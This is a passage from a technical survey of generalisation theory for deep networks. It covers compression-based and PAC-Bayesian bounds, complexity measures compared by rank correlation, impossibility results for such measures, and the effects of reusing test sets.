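| Hand-built | Variational length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution has a variational length about 3,200 times shorter and works on longer strings. Gradient descent from random weights did not find anything close to it. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the shared prior, which collapsed to a single broad peak during training. The hand-built solution for that network uses a prior with several narrow peaks, so weights with repeated values take very few bits to send.

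## Generalisation guarantees from compressed networks

A code for networks can also provide a guarantee about test error. If researchers fix the code before seeing the data, and a network that fits the data has a short description in that code, its generalisation gap is probably small. Researchers have used this to prove upper limits on test error that are lower than the error rate of random guessing, even for networks with more parameters than training examples. Nearly all of these limits apply to an altered version of the trained network.

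### A separate limit for each function

The uniform bound for a finite class treats all of its functions alike. The countable-hypothesis bound gives each function $h$ its own weight $P(h)$. The class can be infinite, as long as one can list its members. The weights must add up to at most 1, and the analyst must choose them without looking at the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class then satisfies

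$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Wilson gives a short proof:

1. For a single function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than $t$ to $e^{-2nt^2}$.
2. Give each function its own tolerance $t(h)$, chosen so that this probability equals $\delta P(h)$. Solving for $t(h)$ gives the square root above.
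3. The probability that at least one function exceeds its tolerance is at most the sum of all the $\delta P(h)$, which is at most $\delta$. The guarantee therefore also covers the function that training selects.

A code supplies the weights. If no code word is the beginning of another, a function with a $k$-bit code word can have the weight $2^{-k}$, because these weights never add up to more than 1. Then $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is $0.693\,k$. (An ordinary computer file does not mark its own end, and adding that information takes about $2\log_2 k$ more bits, which the figures below ignore.) For 50,000 examples and $\delta$ = 5%, the limits are as follows:

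| Length of the description | Limit on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| 1,440 bits | 10 percentage points |
| 36,000 bits | 50 points |
| 144,000 bits | 100 points |
| 52.8 megabits | 1,913 points |

The last row is the small Inception network with 32 bits per weight. Its limit is essentially the same as that of the uniform bound, and just as meaningless. A gap limit of 10 points requires a description of at most 180 bytes, and halving the limit requires one about a quarter as long.

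The prequential code length for CIFAR-10, 45.3 kilobits, cannot be used in the formula because the receiver needs the training images to decode the message, and the weights $P(h)$ must not depend on those images.

### Adding functions that can fit noise

Suppose a class contains 1,000 functions of equal weight. With 50,000 examples, the limit on each function's gap is 0.995 percentage points. Suppose we then add enough functions to fit every possible labelling of the data, and the new functions share half of the total weight. The class can now fit any noise, so bounds based on its capacity are vacuous. But each original function keeps half of its weight, so its limit rises only to 1.03 points.

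If training returns one of the added functions, its bound will usually be vacuous because its weight is tiny. The bound therefore depends on which function training selects, and the mere presence of functions that fit noise barely changes it.

This is also why the bound passes the random-label test. A network that fits every random label determines the whole labelling, so by the counting argument for codes, its description will almost certainly take about 166,000 bits or more on CIFAR-10, whatever code was fixed in advance. The bound on its generalisation gap is then at least about 107 points, which is too large to guarantee anything. With real labels, a much shorter description may exist, but it must be found before the bound can use it.

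### From one network to many

A PAC-Bayesian bound covers a distribution $Q$ over networks, like the one in a variational code, with new weights drawn from $Q$ for every prediction. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In the form that David McAllester introduced in 1999, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{average test error} \le \text{average training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{n}{\delta} + 2}{2n-1}}$$

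The prior $P$ is again a distribution fixed before seeing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$, and the two are equal when $Q$ puts all its probability on one network $h$ from a countable class.

A tighter version limits the divergence between two biased coins, one with the training error as its probability of heads and the other with the test error:

$$\text{KL}(\text{training error}\,\|\,\text{test error}) \le \frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{n}{\delta}}{n-1}$$

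This form of the bound helps most when the training error is low. If the training error is zero and the right-hand side is 0.01, the test error is at most 1.0%. Converting the same figure into a square-root bound would give 7.1%.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied this version to MLPs trained on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. After ordinary training, they replaced each weight with a bell curve centred on its trained value, then used gradient descent to adjust the centres and widths until the bound was as small as they could make it. The prior was also a bell curve for each weight, centred on its random starting value. This choice matters because training moves the weights only a fairly short way from there.

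| | 600 hidden units, true labels | Two layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 600 hidden units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error of the original network | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Training error with randomised weights | 2.8% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Test error with randomised weights | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence, in nats | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
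| Bound on test error with randomised weights | 16.1% | 22.3% | Vacuous |

Across six architectures with true labels, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the randomised networks' test errors from 3.2% to 3.5%. The bounds are several times the test errors but far below the 50% error of guessing. Increasing the number of parameters fivefold raised the bound by only about 6 percentage points.

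The method gives a vacuous bound on random labels, as it should, although this partly reflects imperfect optimisation. Dziugaite and Roy note that the procedure should ideally have widened the curves until the network guessed, which would have reduced the divergence to almost zero. The guarantee covers only the network with randomised weights, not the original network, which lies well inside the distribution and predicts better.

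### Compressing image networks

Arora and colleagues looked for a property of trained networks that makes them compressible. When they added noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, at 10% of the input's size, the noise faded rapidly through the later layers. A network that damps noise this way can be compressed because it also damps the errors caused by storing its weights approximately.

Their algorithm fixes $k$ random matrices of +1s and −1s in advance. For each layer it stores only $k$ numbers, which measure how strongly the layer's weights overlap with each random matrix. Multiplying each matrix by its number and averaging the results approximately restores the layer, with an error that behaves like random noise. If the compressed network has $q$ parameters with $r$ possible values each, and its scores on the training images stay within $\gamma$ of the original's, then with high probability

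$$\text{test error of the compressed network} \le \text{share of training examples with margin} \le \gamma \;+\; \text{constant} \times \sqrt{\frac{q \ln r}{n}}$$

where the margins are those of the original network.

For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, some later layers could be described with only 1% to 3% as many numbers as they have weights, but early layers did not compress. The sixth layer has about 590,000 weights but counts as 3.5 million effective parameters under the theorem. The seven layers with reported figures total about 4.2 million effective parameters, or 84 per training image. The bound is therefore vacuous even without its constants and logarithms, while the original network's error on held-out images was 7.55%. The bound is still far smaller than the earlier norm-based ones.

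The measure behind the bound also changes with generalisation as expected. It kept falling after the training error reached zero, as did the test error. An AlexNet trained on random labels damped noise less well than one trained on real labels. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended the guarantee to the original, uncompressed network, but the bound is still too large to be useful.

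Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) gave the first non-vacuous guarantees at the scale of ImageNet in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They removed many of a trained network's weights, rounded the rest to a few shared values and added random noise. The compressed network took 358 kilobytes to describe, and the bound on its test error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. On MNIST, the bound was 46%.

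Zhou and colleagues call their bounds far from tight, but say the bound would be sharp if a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy could be compressed to 30 kilobytes. The countable-hypothesis formula would then limit the gap between training and test accuracy to about 26 points, close to the actual gap of 20.

### Training inside a small subspace

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) built compression into training. Like one of the two-part codes for CIFAR-10, their method encoded only how far the weights moved along a limited number of random directions. They rounded each distance to one of a few learned values and gave the more common values shorter code words. They chose the number of directions that gave the best bound, and included the bits needed to encode that choice in the description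 length.

| Data | Bound when starting from random weights | Bound after pretraining on other images | Bound with a prior trained on part of the data | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% | 90% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | – | 40.9% | 99.9% |

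The best CIFAR-10 network trained from random weights used 3,500 directions, with one of seven values for each direction. Each value takes at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, so all 3,500 take at most about 9,800 bits, which is about 0.02% of the 52.8 megabits for the Inception network.

But the compressed network fits its data poorly. Its 9,800-bit description accounts for only about 26 of the bound's 58 percentage points under the countable-hypothesis formula. The rest must come from training error, so the network misclassifies roughly a third of its training images, though this is only an estimate because Lotfi and colleagues used a somewhat different formula. The Inception network of 2016 misclassified none of its training images and only 14% of the test images.

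*Position* (2025), an audit of measures of generalisation, objects that a bound that stays low by accepting a large training error may measure the quality of the compression scheme rather than the reason the original network predicts well. It also reports that the divergence hardly changes with the size of the training set, and argues that a good measure should reflect how the problem changes with more data. This second objection is weaker, because the bound divides the divergence by $n$ and so still improves with more data. A rule also does not need a longer description merely because there are more examples of it.

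The comparisons between data sets are more persuasive than the bounds. The group trained a convolutional network and an MLP, each with 500,000 parameters, on three versions of CIFAR-10. On the original images, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. When the group shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network lost this advantage and did worse than the MLP. With shuffled labels, both networks' bounds were 100% regardless of how many directions the group allowed.

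The counting argument for codes explains the last result, since a network that fits random labels almost certainly has no short description.

The bound is a poor guide to choosing a network's size. On CIFAR-10, it was lowest for a network with slightly more than 50,000 parameters, although larger networks usually predict better. Total description length favoured larger networks than the bound did. The shortest total description, covering both the network and the labels, took 8.6 kilobytes, compared with 20.3 for the labels alone.

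### Priors that have already seen some data

The much lower bounds in the fourth column of the table come from a prior built from part of the training set. For CIFAR-10, the group trained a network in the ordinary way on 80% of the training images, centred the prior on it and computed the bound from the other 20%. The bound is valid because the prior does not depend on that 20%.

The best bound came from leaving the network unchanged. This bound amounts to the error on 10,000 held-out images plus a sampling term of about 3.5 points, so the held-out error must have been near 13%.

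This guarantee does cover an ordinary trained network, but it places no limit on the complexity of what the network learned from the first 80% of the data. Lotfi and colleagues therefore argue that such bounds explain no more than a validation score does. Wilson, one of those colleagues, nevertheless cites the 16.6% figure as an example of how tight the bounds for large networks can be.

The CIFAR-10 bound of 35.1% shows that the changes made after pretraining on ImageNet are highly compressible, but it does not explain the pretraining itself.

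### Language models

Text causes two problems for these theorems. The words in a passage are not independent of each other, so the examples in the basic theorem have to be whole documents. Log loss also has no upper limit, since a model can give the correct next token a probability close to zero. Mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing limits the loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 10% share of guessing, the limit is about 13.1 nats.

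In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and co-authors used this kind of smoothing to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. These models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the group had to compress them more than 100-fold. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) say that such heavy compression severely impairs the model.

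Later in 2024 Lotfi's group moved from documents to tokens. Their token-level bound keeps each context from the training text fixed and limits the expected loss on a newly drawn next token. Finzi and colleagues tightened it by taking into account how much the loss varies. Their limit is

$$\text{gap} \le C \ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{loss added by rounding}$$

where $C$ is essentially the length of the model's description in nats per training token, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss. The $\sqrt{2C}$ term comes from smoothing.

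For a typical case, the group assumes 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, which makes $C$ roughly 0.1. The four terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. Adding a training loss of about 2 nats per token gives a limit of 3.8, compared with 10.8 for guessing. The bound is therefore informative, but it is loose, because the actual gap between training and test loss is extremely small when models see most of their text only once.

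The group also evaluated the bound for Pythia models with 70 million parameters or more, trained on a large text collection called the Pile. They rounded each weight to 4 bits. The bound improved with model size because rounding degraded larger models less and their losses varied less. They excluded the 12-billion-parameter model because rounding failed on it.

A second calculation replaced the 4 bits per parameter with an estimate from prequential coding, in which the information in a model grows roughly as the square root of its parameter count. This estimate gave worse bounds than the 4-bit count for the Pythia models, but would give better ones somewhere above 20 billion parameters. Like prequential regret, it is not a strict upper limit on the length of the model's description.

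These models have far fewer parameters than training tokens, so the token-level bounds apply to a different situation from the 2016 experiment. The bounds also do not establish how well a model predicts in new contexts.

The next table shows which network each of the main bounds covers.

| Source | Data | Network covered | Bound | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | New random weights for every prediction | 16.1–22.3% | Test error of 3.2–3.5% for the same network |
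| Arora and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Compressed VGG-19 | Vacuous | Held-out error of 7.55% for the original |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | Pruned and rounded, with added noise | 96.5% | 99.9% for guessing |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Trained in 3,500 directions and rounded | 58.2% | Estimated training error of about a third |
| Finzi and colleagues | Typical language model | Rounded and smoothed | 3.8 nats per token | Training loss of about 2 nats |

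### Does deep learning require rethinking generalisation?

Wilson concludes from such bounds that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In his view, good prediction needs only a class of functions flexible enough to fit anything and a preference for simple functions among those that fit the data. Fitting random labels shows that the class is flexible, which he does not consider a problem. Zhang's group had written that nobody had found a precise formal measure by which these large networks are simple. Wilson proposes compressed size as that measure, based on theorems that are decades old.

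Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the simplicity of a single function depends on how it is described, and that no theorem links such simplicity to good prediction in the way that classical theorems link low capacity to a small generalisation gap. They accept that compression bounds apply to individual networks and can be non-vacuous. But these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior. The argument therefore needs an assumption about the data, and the phrase "Occam's razor" can make that assumption look like a general principle.

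They also point out that Wilson's theorem is essentially a form of structural risk minimisation, a classical method that penalises functions from richer classes more heavily. This raises the question of whether Wilson is describing ordinary regularisation, which gives up some fit for simplicity, whereas an interpolating network fits its training data exactly.

The bound depends on how functions are encoded. Before seeing the data, an analyst could assign a one-bit code word to any function, even a wildly oscillating one. If that function then fitted all 50,000 training labels, the bound would limit its test error to 0.6%. Simple functions get good guarantees only because the usual codes assign them short code words.

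Wilson answers that changing the programming language typically adds no more than a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of training data. For CIFAR-10, however, a single kilobyte is enough to allow a generalisation gap of 24 percentage points.

The guarantee does not depend on the data being simple. If the code suits the data badly, the limit on the error will be large but still correct. Only a limited number of functions can have short code words, so it is very unlikely that one of them will fit a large training set by luck and then predict badly. If a network fits the training data and has a short description under a code fixed in advance, that is therefore evidence that it will predict well on new data. Lotfi and colleagues looked for such descriptions on CIFAR-10 and found them for real labels but not for random ones.

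The bound does not explain why training finds compressible networks. Wilson suggests that flat regions of the loss take up a growing share of weight space as networks get larger. Weights in a flat region need little precision, so they are easier to compress. Wilson cites experiments in which networks trained by gradient descent on the full data set predicted nearly as well as those trained by the stochastic version. In other experiments, researchers drew weights at random until some fit the training data, and these networks also predicted competitively. If that holds generally, good solutions are much more common than bad ones, and the training algorithm matters less than many researchers assume. But Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks favour compressible solutions more strongly.

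The bounds give only partial support for that tendency. Wilson cites the 2022 compression paper among those whose bounds can tighten as networks grow. In its main CIFAR-10 results, however, the bounds loosen as networks grow, although the bound showed a double descent when the number of directions was held fixed. The language-model bounds tighten with model size, but the amount of data also grows. Finzi and colleagues say their analysis gives evidence that the models have low complexity but doesn't explain why.

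The data may be part of the answer. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a proposal by Robert Batterman and James Woodward that real photographs have statistical regularities which deep networks are well suited to exploit. They also cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of standard ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. If so, a compression bound could show whether the bias helps on a given problem, but only after the network has been trained.

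## Ranking trained networks: complexity measures against held-out data

Someone who has trained several networks on the same data usually wants to know which one will predict best. A complexity measure can help if it ranks the networks correctly, even if it gives no useful limit on their error. Researchers have tested many measures by training networks with varied settings and comparing each measure's ranking with the ranking by generalisation gap. If all the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, the gap is nearly the same as the test error, so both give the same order.

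### Kendall's rank correlation

The usual score for such a comparison is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The score is about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Here is an invented example with four networks:

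| Network | Layers | Learning rate | Gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | High | 10 points | 2 |
| B | 8 | Low | 12 points | 1 |
| C | 2 | High | 18 points | 6 |
| D | 2 | Low | 20 points | 5 |

The four pairs that compare a deep network with a shallow one agree, and the pairs A–B and C–D disagree, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 = 0.33$. This modest correlation is positive only because depth affects both the measure and the gap. The measure ranks networks of the same depth in the wrong order, so someone using it to choose a learning rate for an eight-layer network would pick the worse of the two.

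Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, therefore added a controlled score. For each setting, they computed $\tau$ among networks that differed only in that setting and averaged the results over all combinations of the other settings. They then averaged these values across the settings. In the example, the average is 1 for depth and −1 for learning rate, so the controlled score is 0. Among their networks, a measure that reflected only depth and was otherwise random would have had a $\tau$ of 0.36 but a controlled score of 0.11.

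### Norms and sharpness in 2,187 networks

Jiang's group chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained the resulting $3^7 = 2{,}187$ convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset, of house-number photographs, brought the total to more than 10,000. They tested over 40 complexity measures. They stopped training when the log loss reached 0.01 nats per example, because otherwise the remaining training loss could have predicted much of the ranking.

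Several of the measures were based on sharpness, which is how much small changes to the trained weights worsen the fit to the training data. The group looked for the largest change that kept the training error at or below 10%. In one version, the change is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and sharpness is $1/\sigma^2$. In the worst-case version, each weight may move by up to $\alpha$ in whichever direction increases the training error most, and sharpness is $1/\alpha^2$.

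Suppose a model has one weight and a loss of $\frac12 h(w-\hat w)^2$, and the loss may rise by at most 0.1. If the curvature $h$ is 20, the weight can move 0.1 from $\hat w$ and the sharpness is 100. If $h$ is 0.2, the weight can move 1 and the sharpness is 1.

Sharpness in this form depends on how the weights are scaled. A network that computes $abx$ represents the same function whether $a = b = 1$ or $a = 100$ and $b = 0.01$, but adding 0.1 to $b$ changes the slope from 1 to 1.1 in the first case and from 1 to 11 in the second. According to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), Laurent Dinh and co-authors showed in 2017 that this dependence makes it easy to construct networks that predict well and are arbitrarily sharp. A relative version of sharpness, which changes each weight in proportion to its size, avoids the problem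 in this example.

The table shows selected results. The last two rows are benchmarks in which the group ranked the networks by their actual gaps plus random errors.

| Measure | $\tau$ | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
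| Variation of the gradient at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Path-norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Worst-case sharpness combined with the size of the weights | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness, relative version | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Actual gap with errors of about 5 points | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Actual gap with errors of about 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral bound closely resembles the margin bound of Bartlett's group, whose normalised margins separated true from random labels. Here its correlation with the gap was negative for each of the seven settings. A measure can therefore pass the random-label test and still rank networks trained on real labels in roughly the wrong order. Depth accounts for much of this failure, because deeper networks had larger products of norms but smaller gaps. Similarly, dropout usually reduced the gap but increased several of the norms.

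Relative sharpness did best, with a positive correlation for all seven settings, but rules of thumb matched or beat it for some of them. Among networks that differed only in dropout, the rule that more dropout means a smaller gap scored 0.97, while relative sharpness scored 0.15. For depth, the rule that deeper is better scored 0.91, against 0.82 for relative sharpness. All the networks were fairly small image classifiers trained without data augmentation, so the results may not hold for other kinds of model.

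### Failures hidden by averages

A good average can hide settings in which a measure is always wrong. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst case. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, and trained each configuration from ten random seeds. They counted how often each of 24 measures wrongly predicted which network had the larger generalisation gap, making about 1.6 million comparisons in total. They left out comparisons where the gaps were too close to tell apart.

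Every complexity measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of configurations. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the generalization gap, although some norm-based ones rose with the amount of data in small networks. Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. No measure was reliable when depth changed, but a few PAC-Bayesian ones worked in many cases.

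Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width remained after the group removed those dominated by noise. The networks were all so overparameterised that widening them hardly changed the generalisation gap. Earlier tests that kept such comparisons partly scored measures on how well they predicted random variation.

Judging a measure by its worst case is harsh, since one failure among hundreds of comparisons is enough for it to fail completely. The failures show that these measures do not capture a general cause of good prediction, though a practitioner might still accept one that is right 90% of the time. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier whose error bound depends on the length of its weight vector. Doubling the weights after training doubles the bound but does not change any predictions, so the error stays the same. The length reflects how the data and the training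 method interacted.

In 2020, several of the researchers behind both studies organised a public contest for complexity measures that accurately predict how well trained networks generalise (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, 2020). One entry, *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), examined the networks' internal representations of the data.

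A measure's score could vary widely between collections of networks. The contest scored measures using mutual information, which is zero if a measure gives no information about which of two networks has the larger gap. In a forum post titled *explain the baseline behavior*, a contestant reported that the contest's sharpness baseline scored 0.104 on one public task and 0.005 on another.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

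Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested whether these measures stay stable under small changes to training that barely affect test error. The path-norm, one of the better measures in the 2019 study, was unstable. For a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures of clothing with stochastic gradient descent, the path-norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, it was near 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth brought it back above 100,000.

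The measure also kept changing after the network had fitted every training example. Reducing the learning rate reversed the relationship between the measure and the number of corrupted labels.

PAC-Bayesian measures based on the weights were more stable, but they typically changed little when labels were corrupted, so they did badly on a version of the random-label test. One of them also gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although these datasets differ greatly in difficulty.

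A bound based on the marginal likelihood did much better, rising smoothly with label corruption and ranking the three datasets correctly. It uses the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels, which Zhang and Louis estimated with a Gaussian process. But the bound depends only on the architecture and the data, so it cannot help anyone choose a learning rate or an optimiser.

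Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, asked whether earlier studies had lost information by combining sharpness and norms into a single number. They kept the two separate and compared only pairs of networks in which one was lower on both. The contradiction rate is the share of those pairs in which that network had the larger generalization gap, so measures unrelated to the gap would give a rate of about 50%.

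| Networks | Curvature at the minimum, with size of weights | Response to large changes, with size of weights | Response to large changes, with size of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Vision transformer trained with AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |
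| Four architectures together | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |

The size of the change to the weights mattered most. Classical curvature describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas the better version used random changes with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. Combining this measure with the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images was also more reliable than combining it with the size of the weights, particularly across architectures.

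These rates are impressive, but they cover only the easier comparisons, because the method makes no prediction when one network is flatter and the other has smaller outputs. The group also measured the gap in log loss, which rises when a network is more confident in its mistakes. Larger outputs usually mean greater confidence, so part of the last column's success may come from the choice of loss. Cheng and colleagues did not test random labels.

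Sharpness looks less promising for transformers. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tested several measures on GPT-2, an early language model, trained on Wikipedia articles, and found that classical sharpness did not reliably predict the gap. With AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser common for language models, the correlation was strongly negative, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) found that existing sharpness measures also failed to track the gap consistently across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, although the paper's new version did.

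### Why no measure can be accurate everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that some of these difficulties are unavoidable. Their first result covers any estimate of the test error that uses only the training set and the function that training returned. A simple case shows the idea:

1. Suppose there are 100,000 possible images in two classes, and the model class can produce every labelling of them. The training set contains 50,000 of the images, and the labels of the others are unrelated to those.
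2. One procedure ignores the data and always returns the same function $h$, which happens to be correct. Its error is zero.
3. Another procedure chooses at random among all the functions that fit the training set, and also returns some function that fits. It gets about half of the other 50,000 images wrong, so its error over all the images is about 25%.
4. The function and the training set look the same in both cases, so the estimate has to treat them alike. Any number it gives must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

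The theorem shows that when the number of training examples is at most half the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, any such estimate fails for a large share of combinations of training procedures and data sources.

An estimate could avoid this problem by also taking the training procedure into account, but the second result shows that there is still a trade-off. A parity function checks whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If there are fewer examples than bits, several parity functions fit the data, and the procedure has to favour some of them. The error can be zero if the true function is one of those and 50% if it isn't, even though the training data look the same. Any estimate must therefore be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

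For the procedures the group studied, any estimate is off by at least 25 points with a probability of at least 14% when the true function is drawn from a suitable mixture. With 11 labels instead of two, these figures rise to about 45 points and more than 40%.

Both results require the estimate to be accurate for every possible relation between inputs and labels. Photographs and their true labels are a very special case, and the theorems do not rule out a measure that works well for them. They also do not rule out measures that rank networks correctly without estimating their errors. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far the results apply to existing bounds. They recommend that anyone proposing a new bound state which data sources or training procedures it is meant for.

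### Held-out data for one network and for many

Held-out examples get around these results because they provide new information about the true labels. If nobody has looked at the held-out set while choosing the candidates, the uniform bound for a finite class applies to them. For $k$ networks and $m$ held-out examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured error is within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2m}}$$

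of the true one. The class contains only the candidates, not every function that the architecture can express, so the number of weights plays no part. With 10,000 test images and $\delta$ = 5%, the limits are as follows:

| Candidates | Largest difference between measured and true error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 10 | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points |

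The candidate with the lowest measured error has a true error at most $2\epsilon$ above that of the best candidate. For 1,000 networks, $2\epsilon$ is 4.6 percentage points.

Candidate networks are usually tested on the same images, which makes comparisons more precise than separate test sets would. Suppose one network misclassifies 14% of the 10,000 images and another misclassifies 15%. If only the first is right on 350 images and only the second is right on 250, the difference in error rate has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. With separate test sets of the same size, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points.

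The benchmarks in the 2019 study show how far complexity measures are from this precision. For a network with an error of 15%, an estimate from about 320 images has a standard error of 2 points, and one from about 50 images has a standard error of 5 points. The best sharpness measure had a $\tau$ of 0.48, compared with 0.44 for the benchmark with errors of 5 points, so in the overall ranking it did only slightly better than about 50 held-out images would. In the controlled comparisons, it did about as well as a few hundred would. The prequential regret reached higher correlations in its own tests, but it amounts to a form of repeated validation.

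### Reusing a test set

The formula for $k$ candidates assumes that the test results do not influence which networks become candidates. Researchers routinely break this assumption by looking at published test scores and building on the models that scored best. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that later models then depend on the test data, so the usual guarantee does not apply.

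Using test scores to construct a new candidate can greatly inflate its score on the same test set. Suppose a two-class test set has 10,000 labels, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. They reverse every set that scores below 50% and then take a majority vote for each image. After the reversals, each set beats chance by only about 0.4 points on average, but the vote scores about 60%. On new images, the vote would be right half the time. That is a difference of about 10 points, while the formula for 1,001 fixed candidates would have allowed only 2.3.

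Real benchmarks have held up much better than this. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that existing models ranked very similarly on the new images and the old ones, even though the old ones had been heavily reused for years. Roelofs and colleagues studied contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on a public test set but a private one decides the winner. They found that the public scores predicted the private ranking very well. Scores may be inaccurate even when the ranking is stable, but the ranking matters more for choosing a model.

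Several factors probably limit overfitting to a reused test set. People try to build models that work, rather than combining random guesses to exploit the test set. Successful models also tend to make the same mistakes, so 1,000 of them offer far fewer chances for a lucky score than 1,000 unrelated ones would. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes this effect. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical results showing that a test set is harder to overfit when there are more classes.

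The same paper examined automated searches for good training settings. It looked for overtuning, in which a search ends with settings that do worse on new data than settings it had already found. About 60% of the searches showed none, but in the rest, more searching did some harm.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that researchers also commonly tune models directly on the test set. The paper suggests that they accept this partly because training is so expensive, and because they consider the comparison fair if everyone does it. For a series of contests, *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends the safer practice of keeping several test sets and using each one for validation after its round ends.

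### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, used description length to bound the harm from reusing a test set. General guarantees for adaptive testing are pessimistic, and can become practically vacuous once the number of models tested reaches the square of the number of test examples. Arora and Zhang instead measure how much information about the test set could have entered the final model.

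"Rip van Winkle's Razor" (Arora and Zhang, 2021) defines a model's description length as the number of bits needed to tell an expert referee how to reproduce it. The imagined referee fell asleep when the test set was created, and so knows all the relevant science up to that moment but nothing later. Older techniques add almost no bits, because nobody could have chosen them by looking at the test set, and only later choices need many.

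The countable-hypothesis bound then limits how far the true error can exceed the measured test error, with the number of test images in place of the number of training images. For 10,000 test images and $\delta$ = 5%, the limit is 6.0 points for a description of 100 bits and 13.2 points for one of 500 bits. With 50,000 test images, the limit for 500 bits is 5.9 points. The limit does not depend on how many times anyone consulted the test set.

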